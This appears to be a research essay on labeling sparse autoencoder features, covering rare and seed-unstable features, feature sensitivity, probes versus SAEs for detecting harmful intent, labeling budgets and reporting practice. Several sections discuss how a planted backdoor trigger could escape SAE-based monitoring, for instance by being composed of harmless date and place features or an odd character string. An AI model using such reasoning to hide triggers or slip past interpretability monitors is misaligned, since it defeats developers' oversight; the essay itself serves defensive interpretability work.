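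The training objective helps explain this pattern. A feature for a concept lowers the SAE's error only when the concept appears. If the feature lowers the error by *g* each time, and the concept appears on a share *p* of tokens, the average reduction is *pg*. An SAE with a limited number of features therefore does best to use them for the most common concepts. The researchers speculate that Zipf's law is involved. Under this law, the *n*th most common item appears about 1/*n* as often as the most common one, so the frequency of the rarest concept that fits into a dictionary would be roughly proportional to 1 over the dictionary's size.

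By this rule, capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes a dictionary with about a billion alive features. For a single layer of one model, labeling that many features with GPT-5.6 Luna would cost about $560,000, and scoring them would cost another $7.9 million. The researchers also expect the amount of training text to grow in proportion to the number of features.

A planted trigger could be harder to capture than even a very rare word. The SAE's training data in this study closely resembled Sonnet's, so the researchers couldn't tell which dataset determines whether a concept gets a feature. If it is the SAE's data, a phrase that appeared only in a later round of fine-tuning would get no feature at any dictionary size.

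The model's reconstructed activations can contain information that has no feature of its own. The researchers point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A trigger could work the same way. If it is a certain date together with a certain place, ordinary date and place features might represent it, and their labels would all be accurate and harmless.

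### Features that change between training runs

Even a concept common enough to get a feature may get one in some training runs and not in others. An SAE starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed between training runs. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but not an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

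Other researchers are more optimistic. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports that TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, have a consistency of about 0.80 between runs, where 1 is a perfect match. But Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than the older ReLU type. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, because a high average similarity can hide a sizable minority of features with no good match. A rare feature that somebody is looking for could be in that minority.

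Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near the average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group almost never did.

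The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Removing them also did little harm to the SAE's reconstructions or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to make up for how seldom they fire. Having so little effect is normally a good reason to ignore a feature, but a feature for a hidden trigger would also do almost nothing on average, because it does nothing until the trigger appears.

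The labels of the unstable features are more worrying because they mostly describe surface patterns such as capitalization, punctuation and parts of words. The word "substring" appears in 39% of them, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features. A planted trigger could easily be an odd string of characters, and patterns of that sort tend to get unstable features.

However, some of this instability may be less serious than it looks, because the unstable features together span much the same directions in every run. Each run divides those directions differently. So every dictionary may contain the information a researcher needs, but no single feature represents it reliably.

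The features in a dictionary also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million. For one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, 2% of the features closely matched the 500-million-token version after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was close to the full version's even with little training data, and label scores didn't consistently improve with more. A dictionary can therefore pass the usual tests and still have mostly different features from one trained on more text. The 29% is a little hard to interpret because two runs on the full data probably wouldn't match perfectly either.

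### Features that don't fire when they should

A feature can have a good label and still miss much of the text that the label describes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the chance that it fires on text similar to its known examples. To estimate this, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a feature fires, asked for 10 new ones like them, and measured the share of new passages that activated the feature. They left out labels because a feature's failure to fire on text written from a label could mean that the label is wrong.

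One study tested 2,061 features from a Gemma 2 2B dictionary of 1 million features. Most did well on sensitivity, but some with excellent label scores did not. Of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. If one of those 23 had the label "harmful requests", a monitor built on it would miss at least four out of five such requests, and the person using it could not tell this from the label or its score.

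The generated passages seem to have been fair tests. Human judges compared passages that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real examples that the researchers had mixed in as a check.

Larger dictionaries have lower sensitivity on average, at 0.92 to 0.94 for a width of 65,000 and 0.85 to 0.87 for a width of 1 million. Part of the cause is absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a broader one's cases. A dictionary must be large to have a feature for a rare concept, but features in large dictionaries are less reliable.

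Sensitivity for the rarest features is unknown. Tian and colleagues tested only features that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and that still fired on shortened passages. In dictionaries of 1 million features, these requirements excluded about 79% of the features. Among the features tested, firing frequency had almost no relationship with sensitivity, but that may not hold for much rarer ones.

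### Harmful intent without a feature

These problems matter most if they affect a danger people want to detect. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. For training, they used harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another, and disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks. The hardest test used different datasets, new jailbreaks, and prompts that look harmful but aren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

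A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, scored 0.999 on the hardest test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. So the model's activations contain the information about harmful intent, but no feature in the dictionary captures it cleanly. Someone who labeled every feature and relied on the one whose label best matched harmful intent would have a much worse detector than the probe.

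The dictionary's original training data was part of the problem, since continuing to train the SAEs on chat conversations closed about half the gap with the probe. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did slightly worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE loses some relevant information. Smith and colleagues consider whether harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, or whether the SAE learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. They suspect a mixture of causes.

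Kantamneni and Engels (2025) also found that simple methods matched SAE features on several tasks where the features had at first looked promising. Partly because of results like these, Smith and colleagues' team decided to put less effort into basic SAE research, although they still consider SAEs useful for exploring unexpected behavior. Neither result is directly about rare features. But researchers can collect thousands of harmful requests, and it would be surprising if dictionaries did better on dangers that almost never appear in text.

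### Labels that hide what a feature does

A label can also hide a feature that the dictionary does contain. Explainers usually see the examples that activate a feature most strongly, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming features after these "gives a false sense of security". It says the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, usually fires on something other than the bridge. A possible reply is that strong activations have the most effect on what the model does, and those were almost all about the bridge. That is a good defense if the label is meant to describe a feature's main role, but it is weaker for a safety check, because a dangerous use of the feature might not be its main one.

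A feature's label can depend heavily on which examples the labeler sees. One feature fires on errors in code, including misspelled variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs to functions, but not on misspelled English. When researchers strengthened it, the model produced an error message for code that had no bug. Someone who had seen only the misspelled variable names could easily have labeled the feature "typos". Somebody looking for features that could make a model misreport its results would probably have skipped a feature with that label.

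Three probabilities determine whether labeling finds a particular danger. Let *d* be the chance that the dictionary has a feature for it, *c* the share of features that get a label, and *r* the chance that the label sounds relevant to whoever reads it. If they are independent, the chance of finding the danger is

$$P_{\mathrm{find}} = d \cdot c \cdot r$$

As a rough illustration, *d* could be 0.6, the share of London boroughs with a feature, and *r* could be 0.8, because two of the ten misalignment features that Wang and colleagues studied had labels about fiction and narrative that a reader would probably have passed over. Labeling every feature would then find the danger only about 48% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for a sample of 1,000 from a million. Both values are probably too high for a hidden trigger, which is rarer than a London borough and may look like meaningless text.

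### Whether to check every feature

People who want every feature checked are mainly worried about dangers nobody has thought of. A ranked list has to start from a known behavior, but reading all the labels does not. Writing those labels is affordable, at about $56 per 100,000 features. They can accept that dictionaries are incomplete and still argue that there is no good reason to leave the features they do contain unread.

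By contrast, Smith and colleagues doubt that current SAEs come close to finding a true set of concepts in a model, and aren't sure such a set exists. They argue that many safety goals, including detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, may not require finding every feature, because a decent approximation of what the model computes could be enough. Researchers who have examples of the danger can train a probe on the activations without a dictionary of features.

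The disagreement is partly about which dangers to expect. For harmful requests, the evidence clearly favors a targeted search, because examples are easy to collect and a probe that takes little compute is nearly perfect. For a hidden trigger, there are no examples to train on, so a probe is useless until somebody finds an example. In that case, a list of labels is better than nothing, but the rough calculation above suggests that it would often miss the trigger.

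In Wang and colleagues' study, ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone was enough to find the toxic persona feature. This is some evidence that a targeted search can work without examples of the bad behavior if something else narrows it down, such as the data from a suspicious round of training. But a trigger that affects one prompt in a million could be much harder to detect.

### Ways to find rare features

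The most direct remedy for missing features is to train the SAE on more relevant text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with an ordinary SAE and a small set of example texts about the subject of interest, search a large corpus for similar text, and continue training the SAE on what they find. For physics, they expanded about 9,200 tokens of examples into 13.9 million tokens and trained on them for only 1,000 steps. The resulting SAE had features for many more of the rare words in physics papers than an SAE trained further on general text.

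Searching by meaning with an embedding model worked better than searching by keywords, especially on physics text in a different format. Repeatedly training on the examples themselves improved results on similar text but worsened them on other text, probably because the SAE learned the examples' format.

Even within a specialized corpus, ordinary training favors common concepts. The researchers therefore also tried a tilted loss, which replaces the average error with

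$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{t L_j} \right)$$

Here *L_j* is the SAE's loss on token *j* of a batch of *m* tokens, and *t* sets how much weight the tokens with the highest loss get. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one rare token has a loss of 5. With an ordinary average, the rare token gets 1% of the weight in training, but with *t* = 2 it gets about 97%. The researchers report that this improves the detection of rare concepts but makes the features less precise for controlling the model.

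They also used specialized dictionaries to remove gender information from the classifier that tells professors from nurses, and report a 12.5% increase in accuracy for the group on which it did worst. They needed only five example biographies to find 8 million tokens of training text. They chose which features to delete by measuring the effect on gender-balanced data, not by having someone judge the features' labels. The result is good evidence that the dictionaries isolate the concept better, but it doesn't show that a person reading labels would have found the right features.

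This approach requires knowing what subject to collect text about. A comment on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that SAEs find features in whatever data they are trained on, giving the example of one trained only on chess. For a possible hidden trigger, the best sources are probably the model's fine-tuning data and its own conversations. Ghosh and colleagues instead tested picking training activations that are as different from each other as possible. This often improved label scores but worsened reconstruction, and they didn't test whether it finds more rare concepts. It can't help if the trigger isn't in the text.

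Training several dictionaries with different seeds raises the chance of finding unstable features, which appear in only some runs. If a feature appears in each run with probability *q*, at least one of *m* runs will contain it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ. Nine runs give a 96% chance when *q* is 0.3, but a 95% chance takes 59 runs when *q* is 0.05. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries from the most stable features. These dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones. Someone searching for a rare danger should keep the unstable features too, even though most of them will be uninteresting.

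Sampling can also favor features that seldom fire. Suppose all ten relevant features are among the rarest 100,000 in a dictionary of 1 million. Drawing a sample of 1,000 from that group, rather than from the full dictionary, raises the chance of finding at least one from 1% to about 10%. Labeling the entire group would cost only about $56, so the main obstacle is finding enough text. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens needs about 400 million tokens to provide the 40 passages that Paulo and colleagues give their explainer. Smith and colleagues recommend giving common features more weight when judging how interpretable a dictionary is. That makes sense for their purpose, but it gives a rare trigger almost no weight.

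The last remedy is to watch for unfamiliar features while people are using the model. The developer records which features fired during testing, and the system flags any feature that fires for the first time in real use and requests a label. The number of flags is predictable. If feature *i* fires on a share *p_i* of tokens and testing covers *T* tokens, the expected number of new features on the next token is

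$$\sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)^T \approx \frac{1}{T} \sum_i T p_i (1 - p_i)^{T-1} \approx \frac{f_1}{T}$$

where *f*₁ is the number of features that fired exactly once in testing. Statisticians know this as the Good–Turing estimate. If 5,000 features fired exactly once in 10 million tokens, users would set off about 500 new features in the first million tokens, and labeling those would cost about 28 cents. The rate falls as more features become familiar. It would start higher if users write about different things from the test texts, which is likely.

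Most flagged features would be harmless, such as one for the name of a small town. To find the dangerous ones, the system could look first at new features that strongly influence the model's output, or at those that fire just before the model uses a tool. A label based on a single passage will be poor, so each flagged feature would also need tests on new sentences. The system might flag a planted trigger the first time anyone used it, though possibly after the harm was done. If the dictionary has no feature for the trigger, there is nothing to flag. A sudden rise in the SAE's reconstruction error might give some warning, but harmless unusual text often has a high error too.

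## Combining cheap labels for all with careful labels for a few

Researchers don't have to choose between labeling every feature properly and leaving most of them blank. In a tiered scheme, every feature gets a rough label, and better labels go to the features that somebody will use:

1. Every feature gets a rough label, made without a language model or with the cheapest one available.
2. A random sample of about 1,000 features gets ordinary labels and scores, which show how good the dictionary is on average.
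3. Features on a priority list or in an attribution graph get ordinary labels and scores too.
4. Features that somebody asks about, or that meet a rule for extra attention, get a careful label from an explainer that runs experiments.

The rough labels make the whole dictionary searchable and give a first guess about features that nobody selected for careful labeling. Many of those guesses are bad, and each method fails on different features.

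### Lists of tokens

The simplest rough label is a list of the tokens on which a feature fires most strongly. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, made such lists for a dictionary of 131,072 features from GPT-OSS-20B. They ran 83.5 million tokens of math problems through the model and recorded each feature's highest strength on each token. The five tokens with the highest strengths became the feature's label. After one pass, 99.0% of the features had a label, and the rest had never fired.

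Many of these labels are hard to interpret. One consists of "sides", "ors", "have", "one" and "frog", and another of "3", "75", "36", "4" and "30". The token "frog" probably comes from a word problem, since the corpus was all math. The method keeps only the maximum, so a single odd occurrence can put a token on the list.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the lists to compare SAE features with their own method of summarizing a model's reasoning. A language model described a solution using only the lists for the ten strongest features in each stretch of 50 tokens. Judges rated how well this description matched one based on the text itself. The SAE descriptions averaged 3.5 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for Ustaomeroglu and Qu's method. Poor labels may explain part of the gap, but the test can't separate their effect from that of unhelpful features.

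A token list is enough when a feature responds to only a few tokens. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) counts how many tokens or short sequences cover at least 95% of a neuron's activations. In the lower half of the largest models in that study, a substantial share of neurons needed only one to five tokens. For SAE features, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, calculated an effective number of tokens:

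$$m = \exp\left(-\sum_v p_v \log p_v\right)$$

Here *p_v* is token *v*'s share of the feature's average squared strength. A feature that responds equally to three tokens has an *m* of 3, and one with 90% of its strength on one token and 10% on another has an *m* of about 1.4. Gao and colleagues found two clusters of features in one dictionary. All features in the smaller cluster, about a quarter of the total, had values below 100, while some in the larger cluster had values up to 1,000. A list of five tokens can't describe a feature with a value that high. Printing *m* next to each list would show readers when to distrust it, and the same pass through the corpus provides the numbers.

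Lists of input tokens also fail for features that are best understood by their effect on the output, such as the one that makes Gemma write about reputation. The promoted-token lists that Liu and Deng read from a dictionary's weights help with some of these, and they can cover features that never fired in the corpus. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features with a coherent list of promoted tokens rises from almost zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last one. In Gemma 2, the share is lowest in the middle layers. Some features without a coherent list may have effects that no token list can describe. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can change which tokens the next layer attends to, or how much attention a token receives, without favoring any particular word.

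Adding promoted tokens to a feature's strongest passages may not help much either. An experiment published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread measured how well different kinds of information identify the right feature among several candidates. The score is 0 if the right feature always ranks first, and guessing would give about 0.5. The strongest passages alone scored 0.457, and adding promoted tokens improved this only to 0.446. Adding the later features that each feature influences most brought it to 0.381. Anyone who already has those connections, for example from building attribution graphs, should probably include them in the rough label.

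### Patterns of tokens

Neuron to Graph, a method by Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, also takes the surrounding words into account. It turns a neuron's strongest passages into patterns that a program can match:

1. Find the token on which the neuron fires most strongly, and add the tokens before it one at a time until the neuron reaches at least half of its original strength.
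2. Replace each earlier token with padding. If the neuron's strength drops a lot, that token stays in the pattern. Otherwise it becomes a wildcard.
3. Have a small language model suggest substitutes for the important tokens, and keep those on which the neuron still fires at more than half strength.
4. Merge the sequences into a tree that predicts the neuron's strength on new text.

Foote and colleagues tested this on every neuron in a six-layer model, using ten passages to build each pattern and ten to test it. They compared the method with a plain list of tokens and with a list of exact sequences, each containing a token and the five before it. In the table, precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the share of real firings that the method predicted.

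| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| List of tokens | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Exact sequences | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

Token lists catch most firings but predict far too many, while exact sequences are usually right but miss most firings. Neuron to Graph falls between the two. Like token lists, it does worse in later layers, where neurons respond to more abstract ideas expressed in more varied wording.

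Gao and colleagues applied an improved version to SAE features in GPT-2. For a feature that seems to fire on pranks and puns, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For one that fires on digits inside dates and codes, precision and recall were both about 0.05. They say the method captures only very simple patterns. The method worked best in early layers, where Paulo and colleagues found that labels written by a language model score lowest, so the two kinds of label may complement each other.

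Patterns can also be more exact than sentences. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored well under the older simulation method. Programs can also search and compare patterns directly. Foote and colleagues searched for patterns in which the same token appears as both context and trigger, and found a neuron that responds to repeated sequences of almost any kind.

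The method is no longer obviously cheap, though. Processing all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours, or about 9.4 seconds per neuron, on one Tesla T4, an older graphics card. At that speed, ten million features would take 26,000 hours, which would cost about $9,000 if the card rents for 35 cents an hour. Labels from GPT-5.6 Luna would cost $5,600. A newer card would be faster, but a larger model would be slower. The better reason to use patterns now is that people can search and test them exactly.

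### Sorting with text embeddings

An embedding model can help decide what kind of label a feature needs. For each feature, a program takes the ten strongest passages and cuts several pieces from each: the token on which the feature fires most, the token after it, a few words around it, and the whole passage. It embeds the pieces and checks which type is most alike across the ten passages. Longer pieces of ordinary text may resemble each other more than single tokens do, so each type needs its own baseline:

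$$c_w = \frac{\bar{s}_w - \mu_w}{\sigma_w}$$

Here, *s̄_w* is the average similarity between pairs of the feature's pieces of type *w*, and *μ_w* and *σ_w* are the mean and standard deviation of that average for random sets of pieces. If the strongest tokens have the highest *c*, a token list is probably enough. If the following tokens have the highest *c*, the feature needs a "say" label. A high value for whole passages suggests a topic. If every value is low, the program can mark the feature as unclear without generating a label.

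Parkhamchuk and Payne's expert described one feature as firing on parts of "so far", "thus far" and "to date". The single tokens "so", "thus" and "to" have little in common, but the phrases mean nearly the same thing, so a good embedding model would put the feature in the phrase category. A weaker one might rely on the individual tokens and mark the feature as unclear.

Embeddings are poor at detecting patterns subtler than shared words or topics, as the weak results of Paulo and Belrose's embedding test suggest. A feature that tracks sarcasm or a flaw in an argument could easily look unclear, because its passages have neither in common. Researchers should therefore sample from the "unclear" features rather than discard them.

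### A budget for ten million features

Suppose that a model's dictionaries contain ten million features in total. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- Luna charges $56 to label 100,000 features and $790 to score them, with detection and fuzzing on 100 passages each.
- Collecting example passages costs the same under both plans, so the table leaves it out. The token lists come from the same run.
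- Embedding takes 410 tokens per feature at 13 cents per million tokens, the average price that Paulo and colleagues give.
- Each of the 1,000 attribution graphs has 585 features and costs 40 cents to label and group. No feature appears in two graphs.
- People ask about 10,000 different features in a year. An agent labels each for 13 cents, the upper end of the cost in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. This agent proposes competing explanations and tests them with targeted prompts.
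- Once every feature has a label and a score, graphs and requests cost nothing more.

The last assumption favors full labeling, since graphs would still need grouping. So does the assumption that graphs share no features.

| Item | Label and score everything | Tiered scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for all features | $5,600 | – |
| Scores for all features | $79,000 | – |
| Token lists for all features | – | $0 |
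| Embedding sort for all features | – | $530 |
| Random sample of 1,000, labeled and scored | – | $8 |
| 1,000 graphs, labeled and grouped | – | $400 |
| Scores for the features in the graphs | – | $4,620 |
| 10,000 requests | – | $1,300 |
| Total | $84,600 | $6,900 |

The sample costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to make it smaller. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), a study of a new type of SAE, describes a pilot with 200 features per SAE in which the new type's rarely firing features seemed easier to interpret than those of the other SAEs. This difference disappeared with 1,000 features per SAE.

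Almost the entire difference between the two totals comes from scoring. To find out when full coverage becomes the better buy, let *F* be its cost, *A* the cost of the tiered scheme without requests, and *q* the price of one request. Full coverage is cheaper once the number of different features people ask about, *R*, satisfies

$$R > \frac{F - A}{q}$$

The table gives the break-even number of requests. In the right-hand column, neither plan scores the graph features or the full dictionary, so *F* is $5,600 and *A* is about $940.

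| Price per request | Against labels and scores for all | Against labels only for all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 cents (ordinary label, scored) | 9.3 million | 550,000 |
| 13 cents (agent with targeted prompts) | 608,000 | 36,000 |
| 39 cents (cheapest run of Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent) | 203,000 | 12,000 |
| $1.70 (their most expensive run) | 46,000 | 2,700 |

Few teams will ask about 608,000 features in a year, but visitors to a busy public website might ask about 36,000. The comparison also assumes that people would accept the stored label. Anyone who wants the results of an agent's experiments would have to pay for them under either plan.

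If every price fell by 90%, the break-even points would stay the same, but the saving would shrink from $78,000 to $7,800. Some groups would pay $7,800 to avoid managing several tiers. A large-batch discount that halved the price of the full run would lower the break-even from 608,000 requests to 283,000, at 13 cents per request.

A good compromise is to run detection on 14 passages per feature, as SAEBench does, which would cost a little over $5,000 for the whole dictionary. With Luna labels for every feature, the total is about $11,000, not much more than the tiered scheme. Individual scores would be noisy, but they would identify many of the worst labels. For ten million features, Luna labels with these scores are probably a better base than token lists. For the 1.05 billion features in the Gemma Scope 2 release, where writing labels alone would cost about $590,000, token lists are still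 the practical choice.

### When a feature deserves a better label

**Low scores.** A low score shows that a label failed but not why, so a second attempt should use different evidence, such as what the model writes under steering. To score a label *z* of that kind, Paulo and colleagues measure how much more likely a language model finds the label after reading text written under steering:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

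They compare features only at equal steering strength, measured by how far steering shifts the model's predictions, because strong enough steering could make any feature look clear by forcing the model to write the same words every time.

A low score alone is too broad a criterion for sending a feature to an agent. Having an agent label the worst-scoring tenth of ten million features at 13 cents each would cost $130,000, more than labeling and scoring every feature in the first place. It makes more sense to send a low-scoring feature to an agent only if it also appears on a priority list, in a graph or in a request.

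**Strong effects.** A good label score doesn't show which features matter most to the model. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranks 90 SAEs by their label scores and by how well they work for steering. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of about 0.30, which means the SAE with the higher label score was also better for steering in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The paper compares whole dictionaries, but its result supports ranking individual features by effect separately from score. The effect should be measured on a particular behavior, such as refusing a request, rather than on the model's predictions in general.

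Researchers can keep a set of texts that matter for safety, such as jailbreaks, data from a suspicious round of training, and the steps just before an agent uses a tool. A feature moves up the priority list if it fires more often on these than on similar ordinary text. The rule should be explicit, as it is in *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding where two language models perform differently. *BehaviorBox* ignores features that fire on fewer than 10 words, then keeps only those whose strongest examples show a median difference between the models above 0.1 in probability or above 1 in log-probability. The log-probability condition catches rare words, whose probabilities are too small to differ by 0.1. A minimum of 10 firings is sensible for comparing models, but it would exclude a feature for a hidden trigger, so a safety search needs a lower minimum.

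These rules could all miss the same features. To check, researchers can also give careful labels to a few hundred features that meet none of them. If those features are as relevant as the upgraded ones, the rules do little to identify relevant features.

### What to report

A public index can list a label without storing any examples to check it against. *Follow the Features* (2026) uses SAE features to choose training examples for language models, and looks up its four most important features on Neuronpedia. Two had labels but no stored activations, so nobody could check the labels against examples, and a third had neither. The fourth had both, but its label didn't clearly fit its strongest examples, which were mostly spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's". A report should therefore give separate counts of the features that have labels, stored passages and scores.

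For each label, Tatsat and Shater record the model, the dictionary, the feature's number, the labeling model and the evidence given to the labeler. They also check the label against the strongest examples and use Neuronpedia's description only as a cross-check. Since explainers and prompts change, the report should add the date, the score and the reason the feature got a label.

For the dictionary as a whole, the report should account for every feature. With the budget above, and assuming that 1% of features never fire and that no feature is in two groups, it would look like this:

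| How the feature was chosen | Features | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Never fired in the corpus | 100,000 | Nothing |
| Not selected | 9,304,000 | Token list, untested |
| In one of 1,000 attribution graphs | 585,000 | Label and score |
| Requested by a user | 10,000 | Careful label |
| Random sample | 1,000 | Label and score |

Every feature that fired in this dictionary has a label, but nobody has tested the labels of about 93% of the dictionary's features. Only the random sample supports claims about the average feature, so its scores belong on a separate line. Researchers can also score the token lists of those 1,000 features for about $8 to measure how much worse the rough labels are.

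To repeat the selection, others also need the prompts behind the graphs, the sensitive texts, the thresholds and the random seed for the sample. A published list of unexamined features would let the next group start with those.
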